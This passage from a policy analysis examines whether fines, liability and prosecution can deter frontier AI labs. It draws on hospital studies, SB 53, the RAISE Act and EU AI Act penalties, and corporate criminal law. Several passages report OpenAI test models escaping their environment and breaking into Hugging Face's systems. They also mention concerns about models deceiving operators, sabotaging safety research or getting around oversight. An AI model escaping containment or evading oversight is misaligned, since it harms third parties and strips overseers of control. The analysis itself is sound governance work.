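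As spending on anti-fraud enforcement rose, bills for acute care fell more at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofits, and least at public hospitals. For other inpatient care, mainly in nursing facilities, for-profits and nonprofits responded about equally. These results show differences between ownership types, but the overall effect of enforcement was indistinguishable from zero, possibly because states with the most fraud also spend the most on fighting it.

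The acute-care result might mean that nonprofits fear penalties less, but for-profits also had more abuse to stop. Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied "upcoding", recording a more serious diagnosis to collect a higher payment. Among patients with pneumonia and similar infections, the best-paid diagnosis brought in about $2,000 extra. Between 1989 and 1996, its share of cases rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofits, 23 points at for-profits and 37 points at hospitals that had converted to for-profit status. The share fell after lawsuits and bad publicity.

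Nonprofits may therefore have responded less to enforcement because they were cheating less. In the formula, their managers would have a negative *v*. But Silverman and Skinner also found some evidence that nonprofits surrounded by for-profit competitors upcoded almost as often as those competitors. This is discouraging for OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Google, Meta and xAI.

One cause may be that managers who show restraint lose their jobs. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, studied a 1988 rule change that let hospitals raise their profit margins by five percentage points or more through upcoding alone. Hospitals that had passed up more of this money were more likely to replace their managers with a for-profit management team.

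Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals showed no clear difference in how they responded to a later penalty. From October 2012, Medicare cut payments by up to 1% to hospitals where too many patients with certain conditions were readmitted within 30 days. *Readmission rates in not-for-profit vs. proprietary hospitals* (Birmingham and Oglesby, 2018) compared 2010 with 2012, so it mostly measured how hospitals responded to the threat of cuts before any took effect.

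| Hospitals | Number | Readmissions in 2010 | Readmissions in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 1,908 | 15.78% | 15.29% |
| For-profit | 583 | 16.16% | 15.76% |

Birmingham and Oglesby had expected nonprofits to improve more, because nonprofits had weaker finances and a penalty would hurt them more. They estimated that nonprofits improved by an extra 0.08 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.29 points more to 0.14 points less. The average hospital improved by only 0.46 points, so the data are consistent with a sizeable difference in favor of nonprofits. The study also can't show that the threat caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group of hospitals outside the program.

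*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2026) covers about 4.6 million heart attack admissions from 2013 to 2022. Readmissions fell at nonprofit hospitals for every type of procedure and insurance, but at for-profit hospitals they fell only for bypass surgery patients and people on Medicare, the program that imposes the penalty. This is the pattern one would expect if for-profits mainly fixed what could cost them money and nonprofits fixed the rest as well, though the study was not about penalties.

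Together, the hospital studies suggest that nonprofits start with fewer violations and so have less to correct. They give little support to the idea that mission-led organizations ignore money.

### Companies that foundations own

A hospital is also a poor match for OpenAI because OpenAI is a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. American tax rules discourage that arrangement, but it is common in Denmark. McDonnell and Rozenshtein summarize research finding that foundation-owned companies usually perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with less risk and more stability. Studies of their social performance are scarcer and suggest that they do as well or better. This evidence doesn't show how such companies respond to penalties.

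In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen studied how the foundations supervise their companies. Their data covered 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). Companies did better financially when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management. Their explanation is that distant board members receive information in roughly the form outside investors would, and so come to judge the company as "virtual owners" who care about its profits.

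If that is right, a foundation that is separate from its company should respond to a fine much as shareholders would. OpenAI is far from that arrangement, because almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The restructuring agreements require at least one director besides the safety committee's chair to sit only on the Foundation's board. In Denmark, separation was associated with better financial results, whereas people who want more of it at OpenAI usually hope it will make the Foundation more independent on safety. The effect at OpenAI might depend on whether the separate directors mostly see safety reports or financial ones.

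### Who would bear a fine

The table shows roughly who would lose what if a sanction lowered the value of OpenAI or Anthropic by $1 billion. It uses the ownership figures given earlier.

| Who loses | Approximate loss | Say in choosing directors |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| OpenAI Foundation | $260 million | Appoints and removes all of them |
| Microsoft, other investors and employees | $740 million | None |
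| **Anthropic** | | |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees | Nothing | Elect a majority |
| Seven founders | $100 million | Decide three of seven seats |
| Amazon | $146 million | None |
| Google | $134 million | None |
| Charitable fund | $50 million | Very little |
| Other shareholders, including employees | $570 million | Very little |

The OpenAI Foundation has the most formal power over OpenAI and would also bear one of the largest losses. Its $260 million loss would be more than six times what it gave away in 2025, though only about 0.13% of a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation could otherwise spend that money on its chosen causes, which include curing diseases and helping workers adapt to AI. An attorney general might therefore hesitate to fine OpenAI, because the fine would shrink a charity whose assets the office is supposed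 to protect.

The Foundation's directors would not personally lose that $260 million, but they may have other reasons to care about OpenAI's finances. Not For Private Gain reports that two directors appointed in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. As of 2024, when McDonnell and Rozenshtein wrote, Altman, who has the first say over releases, had repeatedly denied owning any of the company. He also called reports of a planned 7% stake "ludicrous". If he still has no shares, a fine would not directly reduce his wealth.

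Under OpenAI's restructuring agreements, its directors must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. This sets *a* to zero in the formula. If the rule is taken literally, a director deciding whether to release a model could consider a fine only to the extent that it would harm the mission, for example by leaving less money for safety research.

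A fine could influence Anthropic's trustees only through its effect on the company's purpose or their own reputations. The founders would lose about $14 million each in this example, but roughly $11 million of that would have gone to charity anyway under their giving pledges. About 13% of Anthropic is destined for charity, counting both the pledged shares and the charitable fund. A fine on Anthropic would therefore reduce charitable giving by about half as much as the same fine on OpenAI.

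At other labs, the people in control bear more of the loss from a penalty. Alphabet's founders, Zuckerberg and Musk each own a great deal of stock in the company they control, so a fine would cost them money directly. How much they would notice depends on the size of the fine, and they could also be pursuing aims other than profit.

### Does formal control decide what a lab does?

Tracing losses to the Foundation and the trustees matters only if they decide what the labs do. Weiss doubts that they do, and argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) that people with formal control of a lab can have less influence than those who supply its essential resources. Investors can provide money in stages and threaten to stop. Large technology companies provide computing power as well as cash. A star founder can threaten to leave and take the staff, and Weiss cites the OpenAI board's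 reversal over Altman in November 2023 as an example.

Weiss illustrates the argument with a startup controlled by a perfectly public-spirited director. Its product has some net value to society, and a safety feature would add 10 to that value. The company's only investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. Closing is worth 0. The last column below was added to his example, on the assumption that a profit-seeking director would release the product in every case.

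| Value without the feature | Public-spirited director, no threat | Public-spirited director, under threat | Profit-seeking director |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 (no release) | 0 (no release) | −15 |
| −5 | 5 (releases with feature) | 0 (company closes) | −5 |
| 5 | 15 (releases with feature) | 5 (releases without feature) | 5 |

When the product is worth 5 without the feature, the public-spirited director gives in to investors, because an imperfect product is better for society than none. Weiss concludes that giving in need not be a sign of corruption or insincerity. Only someone who put minimizing risk above everything else could resist all such pressure, and that person would also give up products that do more good than harm.

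If Weiss is right, fines may work better on mission-led labs than expected from their structures. An investor who expects an early release to bring a $4 billion fine has less reason to demand that release, even if the trustees would lose nothing. But large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as getting early access to a lab's models or selling cloud computing. Amazon and Google might accept their share of a fine on Anthropic if faster releases brought them enough cloud business.

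Formal control still rules out the worst outcomes, which is the best reply to Weiss. In his example, the public-spirited director never releases a product that does net harm, even under threat, while the profit-seeking one releases it twice. The example also depends on the company being young, with one investor and little cash. Anthropic has just raised more than $100 billion, and no single shareholder could close it by refusing to invest again. Computing power is harder to replace than money, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft may keep some of the leverage that financial investors have lost.

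OpenAI's safety committee provides some direct evidence for this reply. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked to delay models twice, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain accepts this as encouraging, although the groups behind it are otherwise critical of OpenAI. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know how long the delays were or what they cost. If they were short and affected only minor models, they would be weak evidence of how OpenAI would act in a conflict over billions of dollars.

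Weiss's other objection is that outside directors know less than the people building the technology. They may miss dangers, or block a safe product because they don't trust a founder who says it is safe. All members of OpenAI's committee are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff.

This limits what a fine can achieve through the Foundation. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed its cyber tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. The people who made those decisions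 may well own shares, but an employee with 0.01% of the company would lose only $100,000 from a $1 billion fine.

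## Are the fines large enough to matter?

American AI safety law caps the fine for any single violation far below $1 billion. The two state laws written for frontier labs set maximums of $1 million and $3 million. The European Union can impose much larger fines because its maximum rises with a company's sales.

### The maximum penalties

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its penalties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document stating how they handle catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about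 risk or compliance, failing to report a serious incident, or breaking the company's own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines.

SB 53's sponsors cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis written for legislators (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Dropping the audits made violations less likely to be discovered. The bill still protects employees who report violations, which should make discovery somewhat more likely.

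New York also cut the maximum fines in its RAISE Act, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary. Legislators removed annual audits, whistleblower protections, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In exchange, New York's financial regulator gets an office that can write further rules and charge the labs for its running costs. A well-funded office might catch more violations than California does.

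The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and allows them only for intentional or negligent violations.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum before amendment | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $10 million | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $10 million, then $30 million | January 1, 2027 |
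| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | – | August 2, 2026 |

By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission had announced a fine on a frontier lab under these laws. The Commission has had little time. It adopted its rules of procedure in July 2026, and models placed on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves fines for cases where those are not enough. This approach probably gets problems fixed sooner, but a lab that expects a conversation before any fine can wait to see whether the Commission notices a violation before fixing it.

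Congress could replace the state penalties. Cooley reports that the White House wants federal law to override them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, and a proposal by OpenAI to base a federal law on state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Congress also copied the fines in those state laws, the maximum federal fine would be a few million dollars per violation.

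Older, more general laws may be a bigger financial threat. Florida is suing OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law, which allows only $10,000 per willful violation, but Florida's attorney general says the total could reach billions, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). A court would have to count 100,000 violations to reach $1 billion, which is conceivable if each misled user counts as one. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't specify how to count violations. If each day of noncompliance were a separate violation, a full year could cost a lab $365 million.

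California has not relied on SB 53 alone either. In November 2026, the California Department of Justice filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

### Eight minutes of sales

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's amended prospectus, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue. A company that only just meets the law's revenue threshold would take more than 17 hours to bring in that much. Relative to revenue, the fine is therefore about 135 times as large for the smallest company covered as for Anthropic.

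For a company with steady sales, a fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales. It equals fewer days for Anthropic, whose sales have grown quickly, because *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) bases the limit on the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had matched it, the year's total would have been $5.6 billion and the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, which is less than a day of current sales.

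Anthropic's maximum fine will be much higher in 2027. The growth rates in Nolan's report imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. If fourth-quarter revenue equals the third's, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion. The Commission could therefore raise the maximum roughly ninefold by waiting a few months, assuming it counts back from the date of its decision.

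| Maximum fine | Amount for Anthropic | Time to earn it at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation, before amendment | $30 million | 4 hours |
| EU, on estimated 2025 revenue | $168 million | 22 hours |
| EU, on estimated 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion | 8 days |

The EU limit on fines depends heavily on who owns the lab. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so it could be fined many times as much as Anthropic for the same violation, even if its AI business were no larger than Anthropic's.

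OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its most advanced models in the EU. If the Commission could count only that subsidiary's sales, the maximum fine might be much lower. EU competition law generally counts the turnover of the whole corporate group, and the Commission will presumably want to do the same here, but no court has yet ruled on the question for AI models.

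Anthropic could easily pay any of these fines. Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Even the $1.5 billion fine would use only 1% of that, although it would be larger than the company's $567 million operating loss for the quarter.

### How likely would a penalty have to be?

To deter a company that cares only about money, the chance of a penalty has to exceed the gain from the violation divided by the fine. The next table applies this to three invented gains. The smallest, $200,000, might be what a lab saves by not preparing a report that the law requires. The largest, $200 million, comes from the earlier example of a lab that skips a safety test.

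| Fine | To deter a $200,000 gain | To deter a $20 million gain | To deter a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | Impossible | Impossible |
| $3 million | 7% | Impossible | Impossible |
| $30 million | 0.7% | 67% | Impossible |
| $168 million | 0.1% | 12% | Impossible |
| $1.5 billion | 0.01% | 1.3% | 13% |

The American fines look large enough to make labs do the required paperwork. Writing a transparency report costs little, and anyone can see whether a lab has published one, so the chance of a penalty for failing to publish should be high. But the fines are far too small to deter a violation that saves real time in the race to release a model. If the chance of a penalty were one in four, the attorney general would need to prove 800 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, to cancel a gain of $200 million, which is slightly more than Anthropic takes in each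 day.

Restoring the original American maximums would still not deter the violation, because a $30 million fine is far smaller than the $200 million gain. From 2027, the EU's limit could deter such violations, but only if labs believed that the Commission would discover at least 13% of them and impose the maximum each time. If it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the fines would not deter labs even if it discovered every violation.

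These calculations count only the fine itself. An investigation also takes up executives' time and turns up documents that other plaintiffs can use, and customers may lose trust in the company. Research on other kinds of fines gives some idea of how much these effects matter.

### When a small fine backfires

A small fine can be worse than none, at least when it is charged to parents who pick up their children late. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centers charged 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for each child picked up more than ten minutes late. Each fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six centers but did not rise at the four without a fine. They stayed high at the six centers after the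 fine was dropped in week 17.

One explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Parents still knew this after the fine ended.

The second explanation is the more worrying one for SB 53. A lab that feared an unpredictable response from California might be reassured to learn that the fine for breaking its framework is at most $1 million. But the experiment is better evidence that tiny fines can backfire than that SB 53's will, because parents deciding whether to hurry are a poor model of a company with a legal department, and California can still sue under its general laws.

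### Who stops trusting the company?

Some companies lose far more from a scandal than from the fine. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. They measured the fall in each company's share price when the misconduct became public, subtracted the parts that reflected the correction of inflated accounts and expected legal penalties, and attributed the rest to lost reputation. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than seven times as large.

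Pollution produced a very different result. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that share prices also fell when companies broke environmental laws, but only by about as much as the legal penalties cost, so reputational damage added almost nothing to the loss.

Misconduct probably hurts a company's business more when the victims are people it does business with. A company that falsifies its accounts has cheated its investors and lenders, who then demand better terms or take their money elsewhere. A polluter mostly harms people who live near its plants, while its customers get the same product as before.

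Much of the harm that worries AI regulators resembles pollution in that it can fall on people who never bought anything from the company involved, such as the victims of an attack carried out with a lab's model. If that harm does not drive customers away, the fine has to provide most of the deterrence. Business customers might still react to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, because they run the same company's AI agents on their own systems and could suffer a similar break-in.

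Lying about safety resembles accounting fraud, since customers, investors and employees all rely on what a lab tells them. A $1 million fine for a false statement could therefore damage trust in a lab more than the same fine for a missed safety test. Anthropic and OpenAI may be especially vulnerable to this damage because both attract staff and customers partly through their reputation for taking safety seriously. No study has measured this effect for AI labs.

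### Two very large payments

In July 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion for breaking an earlier agreement on users' privacy. The fine was 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the percentage that the AI Act allows. Yet the share price rose by almost 2% the day the settlement leaked. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a fine of between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the rise shows only that the terms were no worse than they had feared, and not that the fine cost them nothing.

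In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the 2019 settlement, which included a $5 billion fine, and proposed barring it from profiting from children's data. Meta disputed the charges. If the FTC was right, a fine worth about 33 days of sales did not secure full compliance, though nobody knows how Meta would have behaved without it. The fine's share of revenue matters less than how it compares with what the company stood to gain. Targeted advertising was nearly Facebook's whole business, so $5 billion was a small price if it let that business continue.

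Anthropic's largest payment resulted from a private lawsuit. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, around $3,000 per work, to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge, William Alsup, had already ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that collecting pirated copies for a permanent library was not. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, depending on how the infringer behaved. With about 480,000 works in the class, Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion if it had lost at trial.

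The threat of that liability seems to have changed Anthropic's behavior before anyone sued. According to Alsup's June 2025 ruling, the company became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books for legal reasons and later spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed ones, though it kept the pirated copies. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that a potential penalty deterred a frontier lab. Unlike the penalty in SB 53, these damages grew with the number of books, and authors could sue for them without waiting for an attorney general.

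Obeying copyright law was fairly cheap for Anthropic because it could buy the books. A safety rule that required it to hold back its best model for three months would cost far more, and we can infer little from its copyright settlement about how large a penalty would make it comply.

### Punishing labs for breaking their own promises

Larger fines could worsen a weakness in SB 53, which requires a lab to follow its own framework but sets no minimum standard for what the framework contains. For example, a lab that doesn't hire outside testers breaks the law only if it promised to hire them. A lab can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

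At the current maximum, the financial incentive to promise less is tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab will fail to carry out a promised test, and a 25% chance that it will be fined if it fails. With a $1 million fine, making the promise costs the lab $25,000 on average. With a $1 billion fine, it costs $25 million, and the lab's lawyers would have good reason to delete the promise. If a legislature raised the fine without setting a minimum standard, labs might shorten their frameworks instead of making their models safer.

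The first public complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this classification required special safeguards against the model deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

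OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk is combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in this model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, only indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group whose sister organization sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

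The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not announced a penalty. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that making a vague promise protects a lab almost as well as making none. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for a lab that breaks its own framework, but a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that the lab had misread the framework.

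Three months later, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, dated May 28, 2026. The framework states that it is the company's official framework under SB 53 and is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". The older Preparedness Framework remains in use. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version and lists several commitments that it leaves out or weakens.

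| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and safeguard tests | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Internal safety advisers | Responsible for judging risk thresholds and safeguards | A smaller, mostly advisory role |
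| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered only in some cases |

As one would expect from the incentive, OpenAI now has one document with stronger promises and another that California can fine it for breaking. The new framework also puts the company's legal department in charge of updates, although the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee sees important changes.

OpenAI (2026) describes the arrangement differently, saying that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document also serves as a public summary for the EU's code of practice, and the Commission's power to fine was about to take effect. It is broader than the framework on some subjects, such as harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the framework's tracked risks in 2025, though OpenAI describes its approach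 there as exploratory. It also contains real commitments, such as not releasing a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels.

The timing fits the theory that OpenAI narrowed its promises because it feared penalties, but doesn't prove it. A $1 million fine can hardly have been the main concern. The company's lawyers may have worried more about any finding that it had broken the law, or about giving other plaintiffs a list of broken promises to cite.

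The gap on internal models could matter a great deal, because OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. The new framework covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, so OpenAI and the state could dispute whether it applied. SB 53's duty to report incidents might not have helped either, because losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury.

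A minimum standard would fix most of this. The original RAISE Act had one, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and a lab could not avoid that ban by promising less. The EU's AI Act still has one, requiring providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever they promise in their own documents. With such a standard, regulators would have to decide which safeguards are good enough, a judgment California's legislators chose to leave to the labs.

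### Damages without a limit

Another option is to make labs pay for the harm they cause, with no cap on damages. Damages rise with the harm, so legislators don't have to guess the right fine in advance. Under strict liability, a lab could not protect itself by weakening its framework, because its promises would be irrelevant.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, for which American courts already impose strict liability. Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst disasters, since labs would be unable to pay them and the courts might no longer be functioning. He would instead charge labs for those disasters in advance, by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

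Suppose a careless release has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $50 million, and a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe after which nobody could collect anything. The catastrophe adds

0.1% × $5 trillion = $5 billion

to the expected harm. Ordinary damages would cost the lab only 10% of $50 million, or $5 million on average. To make it bear the other $5 billion as well, a court would have to add

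$5 billion / 10% = $50 billion

in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened. A lab worth several hundred billion dollars could pay that, and it would have a strong reason to prevent even minor accidents.

American courts would be very unlikely to award punitive damages this large under current law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also held that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the ratio here would be a thousand to one. At nine to one, the punitive damages would be $450 million and would add $45 million to the lab's expected costs, less than 1% of the amount the calculation requires. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more.

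Strict liability has other drawbacks. Victims may struggle to show which model an attacker used, or that the attack would have failed without it. A lab would have to pay for accidents but could not charge everyone who benefits from its research, so it might hold back useful models. It would also have a reason to test less, as in Arlen's theory of corporate crime. The first problem did not arise in the copyright case against Anthropic, because the writers could show exactly which of their books it had downloaded.

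The EU has adopted a limited version. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, including AI and other software. It also removes countries' option to cap total liability. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, although courts can presume this in technically complex cases. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

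## Would prosecuting the company or its leaders deter more than a fine?

Fines and damages take money from a lab, but the people who made the harmful decision may lose little themselves. Criminal courts can also supervise a convicted company for years and send the people responsible to prison, a sentence nobody else can serve for them.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation of OpenAI to look at possible criminal charges, as Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. But the case he filed in June 2026 was civil, so evidence on whether prosecution deters has to come mostly from banks, food companies and an aircraft maker.

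### How a company commits a crime

In American federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule, called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), in a 1909 case about a railroad's illegal rebates. Prosecutors don't have to show that senior managers knew about the crime, and a company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the act. English law is narrower and generally requires the involvement of a senior manager acting within their authority (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*).

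Both rules require a human who acted with a guilty mind. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no OpenAI employee chose to attack it. A person who did what the models did would have committed several crimes, but a model is neither a legal person nor an employee. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes the rule that a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", so a company is not guilty if none of its employees had that intent.

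Abbott and Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* explores making the AI itself criminally liable when no human involved has committed a crime. That would deter a lab only if the punishment also harmed the lab.

Existing law may already cover some of these cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and recklessly cause damage as a result. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a prosecutor could argue that a lab is reckless if it tells a capable model to exploit software flaws, switches off its safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. They note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

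A weak point in the argument is that the access itself must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. OpenAI had tried to keep its models inside a test environment. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him, but Morris had deliberately released his program onto other people's machines.

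In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. Cohen and colleagues advise labs to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, including who approved it, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. Prosecutors could also use that record to identify the people who approved each decision.

### Two ways to close the gap

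Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would keep *respondeat superior* and apply it to software. *Employed Algorithms* calls an algorithm "employed" if a company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would be liable for that algorithm's conduct as it would be for a human employee's. His reason, given in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, is that companies are in the best position to correct their algorithms, just as they are with employees. Without a change like this, he warned on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), automation would "increasingly immunize corporations from most civil and criminal liability".

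Slabe has three objections:

- The rule ignores precautions. A company with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none.
- Most crimes require a state of mind, which an AI doesn't have. Diamantis would infer one for the company from a pattern of harmful conduct, but a pattern can be hard to prove. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much work that might take, as it had to trace the behavior of around 1,200 agents.
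- Prosecutors would still have to fit an AI's behavior into the definition of a crime written for people.

Slabe would instead create a new offense, modeled on a British law that makes large organizations guilty of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute. It would not matter what the system knew or intended.
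2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company would count as deployment.

The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. It would therefore be held liable for its own carelessness, and the trial would be mostly about its safeguards. Slabe considered strict liability, which allows no such defense, but thinks convicting careful labs along with careless ones would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is meant to express.

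The defense also makes economic sense. Slabe describes the offense as negligence with the burden of proof reversed, and in Shavell's model a negligence rule can make a company careful even if it could never pay for the harm. The defense would also give a lab less reason to avoid looking for problems, since a lab that had tested very little would struggle to prove it had been diligent.

But a jury would have to decide which precautions were reasonable. A lab couldn't be sure in advance that its safeguards would pass, so it might spend heavily on documents that look good in court. The offense would also apply only after serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI on repairs instead of suing, might not be serious enough.

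Slabe expects few convictions but hopes the threat of prosecution will change how labs behave. Britain's older offense of failing to prevent bribery gives some reason for doubt. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees that had reported the bribery itself. The firm was dormant by then, so the judge imposed no penalty. A year earlier, Rolls-Royce had settled similar accusations for £497 million without a conviction. A frontier lab's lawyers would presumably seek a similar settlement.

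### What does a conviction add?

A federal court can fine a convicted company up to twice what the company gained from the crime or twice what its victims lost, whichever is greater. This is far more than the maximum fine under SB 53, but it may still be too little to deter a lab. If a lab gained $200 million by skipping a test and nobody could prove a loss, the maximum would be $400 million, which would deter the lab only if the chance of conviction were above 50%. If the same decision led to a cyberattack that cost victims $5 billion, the maximum would be $10 billion, and a chance above 2% would be enough.

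Slabe argues that a conviction also condemns the company publicly and lets a court order changes, such as withdrawing a model or building a compliance program under supervision. The supervision probably matters more than the condemnation. *Does Conviction Matter?* (Alexander and Arlen, 2018) argues that a conviction is unlikely to hurt a company's reputation much more than a settlement that discloses the same facts, because customers and investors care about what the company did. An AI lab's employees might care more about the conviction itself, though no study has tested this.

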